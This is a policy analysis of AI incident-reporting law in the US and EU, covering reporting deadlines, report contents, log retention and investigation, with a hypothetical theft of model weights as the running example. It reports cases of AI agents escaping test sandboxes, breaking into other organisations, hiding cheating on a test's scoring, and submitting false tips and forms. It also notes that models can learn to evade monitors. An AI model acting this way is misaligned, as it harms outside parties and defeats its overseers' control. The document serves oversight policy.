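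At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a reporting process. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Force also adopted its charter at the meeting. Stan counts the 120 days from then, so recommendations are due by 12 February 2027, or by 1 February if counted from the announcement on 4 October. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

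Little has followed in public. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that Michael said on 4 November that the Force would publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers "in the next week or two". He warned that without a framework people could trust, Congress might write a law that "could kill the industry". CNA reports that at another meeting on 12 November he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and that the Force also discussed legal protection for companies that come forward. Force officials met the developers again in early December. The commitments that iDNES.cz lists from that meeting concern auditors and an oversight committee, which is due to meet by 31 January.

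So neither the demand nor the White House accord binds anyone as a statute does. The binding duties come from California and the EU, and those of New York and Illinois will follow in January. A developer would still be unwise to ignore the Force. One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving the public, and Michael works for a department that buys AI. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, told an interviewer in October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

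It is less clear who in Washington would understand the reports. The obvious candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

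The federal government has intelligence agencies, which matter a great deal when the suspected thief is a foreign state. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a task force that the Justice Department set up in November on foreign and criminal threats to American AI. The states have nothing comparable, so a federal recipient for reports of stolen weights would be valuable even if the states kept their own recipients.

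### Reporting the same theft several times

If thieves used a stolen model to injure somebody in 2027, its developer could owe reports to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office, and might also report voluntarily to NIST and the NSA. The forms and deadlines differ, and the people filling them in would often be the same people investigating what the thieves took. Four short notices are not an enormous burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The larger problem is that lawyers have to keep every version consistent while the facts are still changing, which encourages them to put very little in each.

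SB 53 partly remedies this by letting Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as compliant while it does so. A developer that falls short of the federal standard violates the California law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

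Because the provision covers guidance documents, a developer could in principle make voluntary federal guidance binding on itself. But the October practices would be hard to designate because they leave out actions that an adversary directed, while California's theft clause covers intruders. Whatever Michael produces might be a better fit if it covers breaches as well as runaway agents.

Cal OES can designate a federal rule that doesn't require reports to be sent to California. Once a developer opted to follow that rule, Cal OES might never see its reports, and the annual summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The state's count could therefore fall even if the number of breaches stayed the same. Cal OES could avoid this by designating only a rule under which the federal recipient sends it copies.

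Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, would go further. Anthropic's bill would pre-empt some state reporting laws, though Baker Botts describes it as an early private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. The framework on which Anthropic based the bill would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The research budget threshold would bring in some start-ups with little revenue. Other frontier developers must report under state law today, but the federal rule would not cover them. If the bill also overrode the state duty, they would no longer have to report to anyone.

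The FRONTIER Act's bar on new state reporting duties would also move towards a single national system. Developers would learn one definition, and one office would see every report and could spot patterns across companies. But the system would depend on one trigger and one recipient. If Congress copied the harm condition, no state could correct the mistake. Under Anthropic's bill, the recipient would be the Commerce Department, which includes CAISSI.

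A federal minimum like the one Lori Trahan now favours, combined with a shared form, would keep most of the benefit. The developer would fill in the form once, every authority entitled to the report would receive it, and states that wanted more could add their own questions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar arrangement, with a single entry point for incident reports under several of the EU's cybersecurity and data-protection laws. Congress could set this up without deciding whether states may go further, and Michael's office could start on the form now.

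## Setting the deadline and what starts it

A drafter should decide what starts the reporting deadline before setting its length, because 15 days from the first alarm can end sooner than 72 hours from the end of an investigation. Press coverage mostly compares the lengths. Infobae, for example, notes that New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15-day one.

### The moments in a breach

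When an intruder copies a developer's weights, a rule could refer to any of six moments:

- Event: the intruder copies the files.
- First alert: a monitoring tool flags an unusual transfer, or an outsider sends a warning.
- Reasonable belief: the developer has enough facts for a sensible person to think that a theft has probably happened.
- Confirmation: investigators establish that a copy left.
- Report: the developer notifies the government.
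- Warning: the developer or the government tells the people at risk.

Some of these moments may never arrive. For example, if the logs no longer exist, investigators may never confirm the theft, and a reporting period that begins at confirmation would then never start.

Public accounts of an incident often don't give separate dates for its stages. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests in 2026, *Oversight letter to Anthropic regarding security incidents* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, asked when each test began, when the model got into the other companies' systems, and when Anthropic learned of it. Anyone judging a deadline needs those dates, because a deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the time after discovery.

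### What starts each clock

| Rule | First report due | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it did |
| California and New York, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
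| Illinois SB 315 | See the Act | See the Act |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure disrupted | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, other serious harm | 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
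| EU AI Act, provider that has not signed the Code | Without undue delay | Not stated |

Although the Illinois law resembles the other two state laws, its deadline may differ from theirs. New York copied much of California's text but shortened the deadline from 15 days to three.

California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but AGORA's copy of SB 53 doesn't define discovery. A cautious lawyer would count from the first credible alert, but a less cautious one would wait until investigators confirmed the theft. The federal rule on health-data breaches handles this better by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that any employee or agent, other than the culprit, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A company therefore gains no time if a manager takes two weeks to read an analyst's warning.

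As first signed, New York's RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident or from having enough information to reasonably believe that one had occurred, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The governor's December 2025 memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, promised amendments and mentioned only 72 hours from a "determination". The final text, which the law firm Wiley quotes, includes both starting points.

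If the deadline starts when a company determines that a breach has occurred, the company can delay it by putting off the meeting at which it would decide. A deadline that starts when the facts support a reasonable belief runs whether or not anybody meets, even if no executive actually formed that belief. According to *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, the New York Department of Financial Services' general cyber rule for the companies it supervises starts the deadline only at the determination. On paper, then, the department will start the deadline earlier for AI developers than for banks.

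The statute's final text joins the two moments that can start the deadline with "or" and does not add "whichever comes first". A developer could therefore argue that it may choose the later one, an argument the missing phrase would have ruled out. That reading would make the reasonable-belief clause almost redundant, and National Law Review advises companies not to assume that they can always wait for final confirmation.

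The Future of Life Institute summarises the reporting periods in the EU's Code of Practice as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Signatories have five days to report stolen weights, even if the model itself took them, which is less time than they have to report a death. The shorter period makes sense because an authority can still limit the damage from a recent theft.

The Code's deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If weights are stolen, the provider knows this as soon as it learns of the theft. If an escaped agent carries out an attack, the provider may find out much later, because it can read about the attack in the news without realising that its own model was responsible. For providers that have not signed the Code, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay". OpenAI did notify the AI Office after the attack on Hugging Face, but the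 Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty has important limits and that similar incidents could still go unreported.

The White House's demand of October 2026 is the least precise. Its Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and added that the process "is not optional", according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). A company that learns of a possible incident on Monday and confirms it three weeks later could report on either date and claim to have done so immediately. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Force has since agreed to develop "early warnings and systemized notifications". Separating warnings from notifications would be useful if each had its own event that started the deadline.

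### Cyber rules with their own clocks

A theft of model weights is also an ordinary computer intrusion, so general cybersecurity rules may apply to it. Three of these rules set reporting deadlines that a developer should know about.

In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule to implement the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The rule would require companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to National Law Review's *Newly Proposed Rule Expanding Cyber Incident Reporting to Affect Financial Services Companies*. The duty begins only once a final rule takes effect. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and then aimed for May 2026. A developer should check the Federal Register for a final rule and its effective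 date before planning around these deadlines.

CIRCIA could matter more for stolen weights than any of the state laws, because it does not require anyone to be hurt. The proposed definition of a substantial incident includes a substantial loss of confidentiality, which seems to fit the theft of a frontier model. The proposal covers companies in critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if they exceed a certain size or meet other criteria. Large developers would probably qualify, though the final wording could change that.

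The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all listed, and Anthropic has filed to go public. The SEC adopted the rule in 2023 to inform investors, so the disclosure is public and the thief can read it too. A company can delay disclosure if the US Attorney General finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, which might well be the case if a foreign government stole a frontier model. Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the requirement, arguing in part that early disclosure helps attackers.

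Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, a covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. NIS2 does not list AI developers as a category, so these deadlines may apply only to the company that hosts the weights.

"Aware" also needs interpreting here. European data-protection authorities, whose 72-hour rule uses the same word, take it to mean a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation after the first alert before the 72 hours begin. Their standard is close to New York's standard of reasonable belief.

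### One theft, two readings

Suppose an intruder copies a frontier model's weights on 1 March 2027. A monitoring tool raises an alert on 20 March, and investigators confirm the theft on 10 April. Assume also that every rule covers both the company and the theft. For the theft to qualify in California and New York, it must already have hurt somebody, and the developer must know that it has. The table leaves out any extra time the law allows when a deadline falls on a weekend, except under the SEC's rule, which counts business days.

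| Rule | Due if the alert starts the clock | Due if confirmation starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, imminent danger (24 hours) | 21 March | 11 April |
| NIS2 early warning (24 hours) | 21 March | 11 April |
| New York (72 hours) | 23 March | 13 April |
| CIRCIA as proposed (72 hours) | 23 March | 13 April |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 25 March | 15 April |
| SEC (4 business days) | 25 March | 15 April |
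| California (15 days) | 4 April | 25 April |

New York's 72-hour report arrives on 13 April under the late reading, nine days after California's 15-day report, which arrives on 4 April under the early reading. Because the two deadlines differ by 12 days, the shorter one produces the later report whenever more than 12 days pass between alert and confirmation. If the investigation took only five days, New York's report would come first under any reading.

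The wording of a rule limits how late a developer can plausibly start counting. Suppose that on 26 March analysts notice that the data sent out of the network matches the weight files in size and did not go to a company server. That should be enough for a reasonable belief, even though nobody has yet traced the files. New York's report would then be due on 29 March, 12 days before confirmation. In California, the developer could still argue that it discovered the theft on 10 April.

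The SEC's rule can also make a theft public before the state receives a report. If the company counts from confirmation, investors learn of the theft on 15 April, but California's Office of Emergency Services may not receive its report until 25 April.

None of the readings starts the clock before the alert, which came 19 days after the theft. The earliest date in the table is 20 days after the theft.

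### How long real disclosures took

Anthropic's false police tip is the recent example with the best-documented dates. A Claude model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. A spam filter had stopped the tip before it reached investigators.

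The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip. Anthropic took 72 days to discover it and another nine to report it to them. Nobody was hurt, so no state law required a report. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from discovery, Anthropic would have had to report by 1 October, six days earlier than it did. It would have met California's 15-day deadline. Even reporting immediately on discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only nine days.

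Finding the event was the slow part. PJ Media quotes Anthropic's explanation that it found most of its unintended cases through a transcript review that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and then widened to less serious events, a sensible order that meant a false police tip could go unnoticed in the records for weeks. An automated check might also have missed the tip, because the model's instructions did not rule out submitting a form. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive.

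The dates are less certain for the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a State Department website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* puts 19 of them in August and one in May, without giving a year. Anthropic told officials on 8 October 2026, according to PJ Media, a commentary site. If all 20 were filed in 2026, as Hoefer's account suggests, Anthropic told the State Department at least 38 days after the August applications and more than four months after the one in May. PJ Media instead dates the August applications to 2025, which would make the delay more than 13 months. None of these accounts says when Anthropic discovered the applications, so they do not show how much of the delay a legal deadline could have removed.

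A reporting rule cannot rely on victims to notice a breach. In Anthropic's more serious cases, its models began breaking into outside companies' systems in April, and two of the three companies did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Anthropic made the incidents public on 30 July (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the July attack by OpenAI's agents itself and disclosed it within days.

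A developer can also tell the affected party about an incident without telling the public. In October, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had got around a paywall on Georgia's voter data to collect vote totals. Anthropic had told the state and the White House about three weeks earlier, according to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*. A source told Axios that federal officials had urged the state to disclose the incident and that the state had not done so. For those three weeks, the public depended on those Anthropic had told to pass on the news.

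SB 53 requires a report to an authority but does not address warning victims. When an agent has entered someone else's system or sent it false information, a drafter could require the developer to tell the system's owner by the same deadline that applies to the government report. The developer knows who the owner is, and the owner may be able to correct a record or fix a vulnerability. After a theft of weights, the developer has no comparable set of people to notify. The office that receives the report is better placed to warn other developers who use the same software, if the law allows it.

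### Fast notice and accurate notice

Companies have good reasons to want time before they report. An alert may be a false alarm, such as an unregistered backup job. Writing to a regulator takes people away from the investigation for at least a few hours. The first account of an incident is also often wrong. For three weeks, Google knew about only the last of Linwei Ding's uploads, so a report made during that time would have been wrong.

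An early account can also hurt the company later. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would interest a plaintiff or prosecutor. If the company corrects the report, they can compare the two versions.

The case for fast reporting is strongest when someone else can still act on the report. A cloud provider, for example, may delete its logs after 30 days. In the example above, a request on 23 March would save the records of the copying, but a request on 13 April would be too late. A late report also delays any warning to other developers.

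The choice becomes easier if the clock starts at reasonable belief, a stage between the alert and confirmation. As an invented example, suppose developers have 20 serious alerts in a year, each following the timetable above, and six reach reasonable belief, including all four that are real thefts. Reporting at the alert warns the government 21 days before confirmation but produces 16 false notices. Reporting at reasonable belief warns it 15 days before confirmation and produces only two. This pattern is plausible because a few days of checking should remove most of the false alarms. Some rules would still have to start the clock at the alert, such as one for an intruder who is copying files at that moment.

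The wording of the report can reduce the risk of error further. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post about incident response, recommends separating what investigators observed from how they interpret it. The developer has the quickest access to the evidence, but it faces commercial and reputational pressure to settle on a coherent story. A report that says "Two terabytes left this server for an address we do not recognise" is less likely to need correcting than one that says "A foreign intelligence service stole our model."

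California and New York require little information in the first report. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four items for New York, which match California's: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The first two can be hard to provide early, because a developer may not know for weeks when the copying happened, and explaining why the incident qualifies requires the legal conclusion that the investigation is supposed to support. The form should accept "unknown" for the date and "suspected" for the incident.

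SB 53 already partly protects a company that gets an early report wrong. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. It also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Neither provision stops a court from ordering the company to hand over the report in a lawsuit.

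### Reporting in stages

A staged rule requires a short notice early and a fuller report later, so one document does not have to be both fast and complete. American rules on stolen pathogens and controlled drugs already work this way, as does NIS2. The EU Code adds updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

Under the Code, if the deadline ran from the alert, the developer could first report the theft of 1 March on 25 March. Updates would follow by 22 April, 20 May and 17 June. If the developer resolved the incident on 30 June, its final report would be due by 29 August.

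A theft of weights has no clear point of resolution, because the developer can almost never get every copy back. If resolution means ending the danger, the updates could continue for years and the final report might never come due. If it means closing the security hole, the developer could file the final report while the thief is still preparing to use the model. A drafter could avoid this by requiring the final report within a fixed time, say six months after the first notice, and a supplement if a copy later turns up.

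California and New York have a weaker form of staged reporting. California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more but does not require it to, and New York's department also permits amendments. A company could file a vague notice on time and never add to it, in which case the state would meet its deadline target but learn very little.

A new rule for weights could first require a notice within 72 hours of reasonable belief, or within 24 hours if the intruder may still be inside the network. A fuller report would be due 15 days after the developer formed that belief, or had the facts to form it, even if the investigation was unfinished. In the example, the notice would be due on 29 March and the fuller report on 10 April. The developer would then send monthly updates until the final report. If the alarm proved false, a one-line withdrawal would end the reporting, and the office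 would not count the event as a breach.

This would require more filings than California does now, but most would be short. Developers would still have 15 days for the part that needs investigation, and the time needed to investigate was the strongest reason for California's longer deadline.

### Periodic reports for lesser events

A quarterly return would suit events that should be counted but don't each need a separate notice. Blocked escape attempts are the clearest example. Others are mistaken access by staff, thefts of encrypted files whose keys are safe, and distillation campaigns. Large frontier developers will already have a quarterly deadline in New York, where guidance gives them 30 days from the end of each calendar quarter to submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, according to National Law Review.

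On that calendar, the state would learn of an event on 1 January 2027 by 30 April, 119 days later, and of one on 31 March within 30 days. Such delays do little harm to a count of trends, but they would be much too long when somebody outside the company needs to act. The false police tip of 18 July would have appeared in a return due on 30 October, more than three weeks after Anthropic told the police. Developers should therefore send a separate notice for any event that reaches an outside party, however trivial it seems to them.

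The return also needs a rule for late discoveries. If a developer counts events by the quarter in which they happened, it will have to keep revising old figures. If it counts them by the quarter of discovery, a search through old transcripts will look like a sudden rise in incidents, as Anthropic's review might have done. Reporting both dates for each event, or both quarterly totals where there are thousands of events, solves this with almost no extra work.

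Lesser events can also add up to a serious one. An intruder might take a fiftieth of the weights each week for a year, and no single transfer would need its own report. The clock for an individual notice should start when the developer has facts that reasonably connect the transfers, even if the intruder has not yet taken all the weights.

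## Specifying the report, the evidence kept and the follow-up

California's reporting form has four required items: the date of the critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. A developer could fill it in on one page. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the reporting section gives Cal OES no express power to ask for more. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies as deciding how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. Even a developer with a legal duty to report largely decides what to report, because its lawyers can keep the statement very short.

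### What four items leave out

If California had required a report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have filed a complete one by giving the dates as 11 to 13 July, citing the deception clause, ticking the box for internal use, and writing that agents in a hacking test had left their sandbox and entered another company's systems.

Arnold and Llerena listed what they still wanted to know that July. Some questions, which they credit to Stephen Casper, concern how alarming the event was: how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the prompts put the agents under strong pressure to succeed, and which safeguards these models lacked that the public versions have. They also wanted to know how OpenAI found the breach, whether it had any warning from earlier incidents, how soon it told the victim, and what it would change before testing again.

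The form could contain the same entries whether a model escaped from a weak sandbox or a strong one, but the difference affects what a government should do. Escape from a weak sandbox suggests careless engineering at one company, while escape from a strong one suggests an ability that every developer should worry about.

Some answers came out later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, the agents had exploited flaws in Artifactory, a package-management service that OpenAI used internally. Early accounts said the agents were trying to do well on the test. After METR's investigation, Arnold and Llerena wrote in a Guardian article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that the agents also wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so they could hide their cheating. If OpenAI had filed the early version in California, SB 53 would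 not have required it to send an amended report.

### The EU Code's longer list

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must report much more, to the best of their knowledge. Their reports cover the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. They also cover the provider's response, the actions it recommends to the authorities, a root-cause analysis, and any related patterns, such as near misses. A provider that lacks some of this information records the gap in its report. Providers must keep their documentation for at least five years.

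The Code's drafters mainly had misbehaving models in mind. The root-cause item covers the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them, but an intruder can copy the weights from a server without ever prompting the model. A form for stolen weights needs its own questions, such as whether the copy is complete, whether it was encrypted, and what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

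### A sample first notice and final report

The sample below concerns a fictional developer, Larkfield, and its model Heron. As in the earlier comparison of deadlines, an intruder copies the weights on 1 March 2027, an alert follows on 20 March, and Larkfield has grounds for a reasonable belief on 26 March. Counting from then, day 3 is 29 March and day 60 is 25 May. The sample assumes a rule that makes the theft reportable even if nobody has been hurt, and it leaves out the reports between those two days.

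| Field | First notice, day 3 | Final report, day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Suspected theft of a frontier model's weights | Confirmed theft |
| Dates | Transfer on 1 March; alert on 20 March; reasonable belief on 26 March | Intruder entered on 11 February and copied the files between 02:10 and 06:37 on 1 March |
| What we observed | Two terabytes went from a backup server to an address outside our approved list | Traffic records and the server's disk show that one full copy left |
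| Model | Heron, finished but unreleased | No change |
| Abilities | Without safeguards, Heron gave useful help with cyberattacks in our tests; summary attached | Outside testers removed Heron's refusals in one day |
| State of the copy | Unencrypted; size matches the full weights | Complete and usable |
| Way in | Unknown | A contractor's stolen password, then a flaw in the backup software; details in a restricted annex |
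| Intruder still inside? | Possibly | No sign since we disconnected the server on 27 March |
| Thief, and location of copies | Unknown | Unknown; we have found no copy on public sites |
| Injuries or damage | None known | None known |
| Evidence kept | A copy of the server's disk; our cloud host has stopped deleting its traffic logs | The host's logs begin on 26 February, 15 days after the intruder entered |
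| Root cause | Unknown | Our monitoring did not cover the backup server until 20 March, and that server could send data anywhere |
| Repairs | Server disconnected; passwords cancelled | New limits on outgoing traffic; on 18 May outside testers tried the same route with a dummy file and set off an alarm within four minutes |
| Requests to the office | Ask the owner of the receiving address to keep its records | Warn other users of the backup software |

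On day 3, Larkfield can describe the model, its abilities and the state of the copy because it knew most of this before the theft. It has to wait for the investigation to report how the thief got in, the root cause and the tested repair. On day 60, it still doesn't know who the thief is or where the copies are, and the form should accept "unknown" for both. Otherwise a developer could put off its final report indefinitely.

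The root cause here is the unmonitored server. This intruder used a stolen password, but the next one might get in another way. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October 2026 calls for root-cause analysis and an after-action report. The guidance does not mention legal privilege, which lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers. National Law Review advises companies to run these investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, so that privilege can apply. A rule should therefore list the facts that a developer must report, whoever wrote the analysis.

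### GovAI's seven recommendations

A form can only collect what the developer kept and found out. The policy brief from GovAI, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, covers the whole process in seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
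4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Kara argues that existing regimes have important gaps, because the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and their victims. But reports to governments are mostly confidential, so the public would not have learned of the incidents from them anyway. Stronger evidence of gaps is that California's officials did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable and that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation.

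A way to trace agents would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker. It would help less with stolen weights, because a thief who runs a copy can remove any label the developer attached.

### Which evidence to keep

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers control incidents, but an investigator of a weight theft would want many of the same records. According to National Law Review, developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool use and written reasoning. They should also preserve, as far as an investigation needs them, the weights, the checkpoints (versions saved during training), the test environment, the network logs and records of any actions that the controls blocked.

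A common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to store a hash with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous hash. If somebody edits an old entry, every later hash stops matching. An intruder who controls the logging machine could recompute the whole chain, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to a separate machine that neither agents nor ordinary administrators can reach. Neither measure reveals events that the developer never logged.

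To reconstruct what an agent did, investigators put the records in order and work out what information it had and what it was allowed to do at each step. Infosecurity Magazine's article recommends recording who owned the agent, what permissions it had at the time, why the system allowed each action, and which documents and messages the agent had read. Messages were important in July, when the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The federal guidance recommends having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family, presumably because a model from the agent's own family might share its faults.

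The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar would treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and rely on the logs of the system it entered. That is sensible, but a victim may have deleted those logs by the time it learns of the breach. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of it 84 days later. If the agency had kept logs for only 60 days, it would already have deleted the ones covering the entry.

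The baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). A year would have been enough in Australia but too short for Linwei Ding's main series of uploads, which two years of logs would have covered in full. The EU Code's five-year retention period would not have helped, because it covers documentation about a known incident, and nobody yet knew there was one.

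Long retention can be expensive. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) quotes a White House budget office memo, which found that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was not cost-effective for most agencies. However, the most useful records for investigating stolen weights take up little space. If the servers holding weights make ten million network connections a day and each record takes 200 bytes, two years of records fill about 1.5 terabytes, less than one copy of Heron. Hourly checkpoints of the same model over a 90-day training run would fill about 4,300 terabytes, and each checkpoint would be another copy that could be stolen. A rule could therefore require everyone to keep two years of access and traffic records, and require developers to preserve checkpoints only after an incident.

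Drafters don't yet have a detailed standard to adopt for these records. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection as an area for future work, and MeriTalk reports that the agency may revise its log-management guide to cover AI.

### Who investigates

METR and Redwood Research were able to examine the July breach because OpenAI let them. In their Guardian article, Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The new body could compel documents and testimony and hire outside experts. To protect developers, it would open investigations only on clear triggers and limit them to the incident, the law would shield certain confidential information, and one agency would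 have priority.

Ortega would also give the investigating agency access to the model. The agency would mostly put questions to it and study the answers, with some access to its internal workings to speed up the work.

The main practical objection is that few people outside the AI companies could do this work. The developer's own staff know its systems best, and each outsider with access to the weights gives a thief another possible way to steal them. An investigator could work on the developer's premises, which would reduce the risk of theft but not the shortage of qualified investigators.

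After a theft of weights, the FBI would probably investigate anyway. But its agents would be looking for a culprit, and they could find one without learning why Larkfield took 19 days to notice the copying. The aviation model needs changing because the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI when a crash appears to be a deliberate crime, and nearly every theft of weights is a crime. The same arrangement would leave the safety investigator with almost nothing to do. A law could let both investigate at once and give the safety investigator the narrower question of how the defences failed.

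A state without such a body could require the developer to pay for an investigator the reporting office has approved. The investigator would send the findings to the developer and the office at the same time. This would suit confirmed thefts of a frontier model's complete weights, which should be rare enough that the cost would be bearable.

### Checking the repairs

Under the federal guidance, a developer should not restart its agents until it has rebuilt the affected systems from clean copies and confirmed that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown all work. It should then replay the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and document the risk it has decided to accept.

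The guidance adds that the procedure for recovering from an incident during training should not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If the developer simply penalises a model each time a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to evade the monitor.

For stolen weights, the closest equivalent to a replay is the test in Larkfield's final report, in which outsiders tried to take a dummy file by the route the thief used. Passing the test shows that this route is closed or watched, but the developer may have missed others, so the test should not replace a broader search for weaknesses.

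Someone also has to check that the developer does what it promised. Ortega would let the agency order every relevant developer to adopt a fix, which would close a shared weakness quickly but could also spread a mistaken fix to the whole industry. The NTSB takes a milder approach, issuing recommendations and publishing whether the recipients have acted on them. The Secretary of Transportation must answer those sent to the department within 90 days. An AI reporting office could start the same way and reserve compulsory orders for developers that ignore its recommendations.

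### Trade secrets and security

An honest root-cause analysis may reveal information that competitors would want, such as how a company arranges its computers or what an unreleased model can do. Redaction can protect much of this information. When a developer redacts the safety documents it publishes under SB 53, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The same rule would work for incident reports, as long as the investigator could see the unredacted text.

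The security objection is harder to answer because a government's collection of breach reports is worth stealing. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruders took any data, but it warned the plants that the intruders might have seen it. The best protection is to collect less. For example, Larkfield could tell the office which backup software had the flaw but keep the working details of the attack on its own premises, where inspectors could read them.

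California's law requires Cal OES to restrict any report related to the internal use of a frontier model to staff with a specific need to know, but it has no such requirement for other incident reports. A report that a released model's weights were stolen might therefore be handled less strictly than a report of a minor mishap inside the company.

### Who may read the report

SB 53 exempts incident reports, the summaries of internal-use assessments and employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a request. The exemption keeps attack methods and trade secrets private, protects employees who report their employers, and helps companies be candid. The limits on passing reports to other authorities protect the same information from leaks. The state's annual summary must be anonymous, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might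 guess whose weights were stolen, so Cal OES has a reason to publish very little.

Outsiders therefore can't compare a company's public account with what it told the state, or see whether the state acted on it. Insurers and evaluators lose evidence about which precautions work. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, did much of the useful early analysis of the July breach because the discussion was public. They also criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, since the federal government may be the only body able to act on those assessments.

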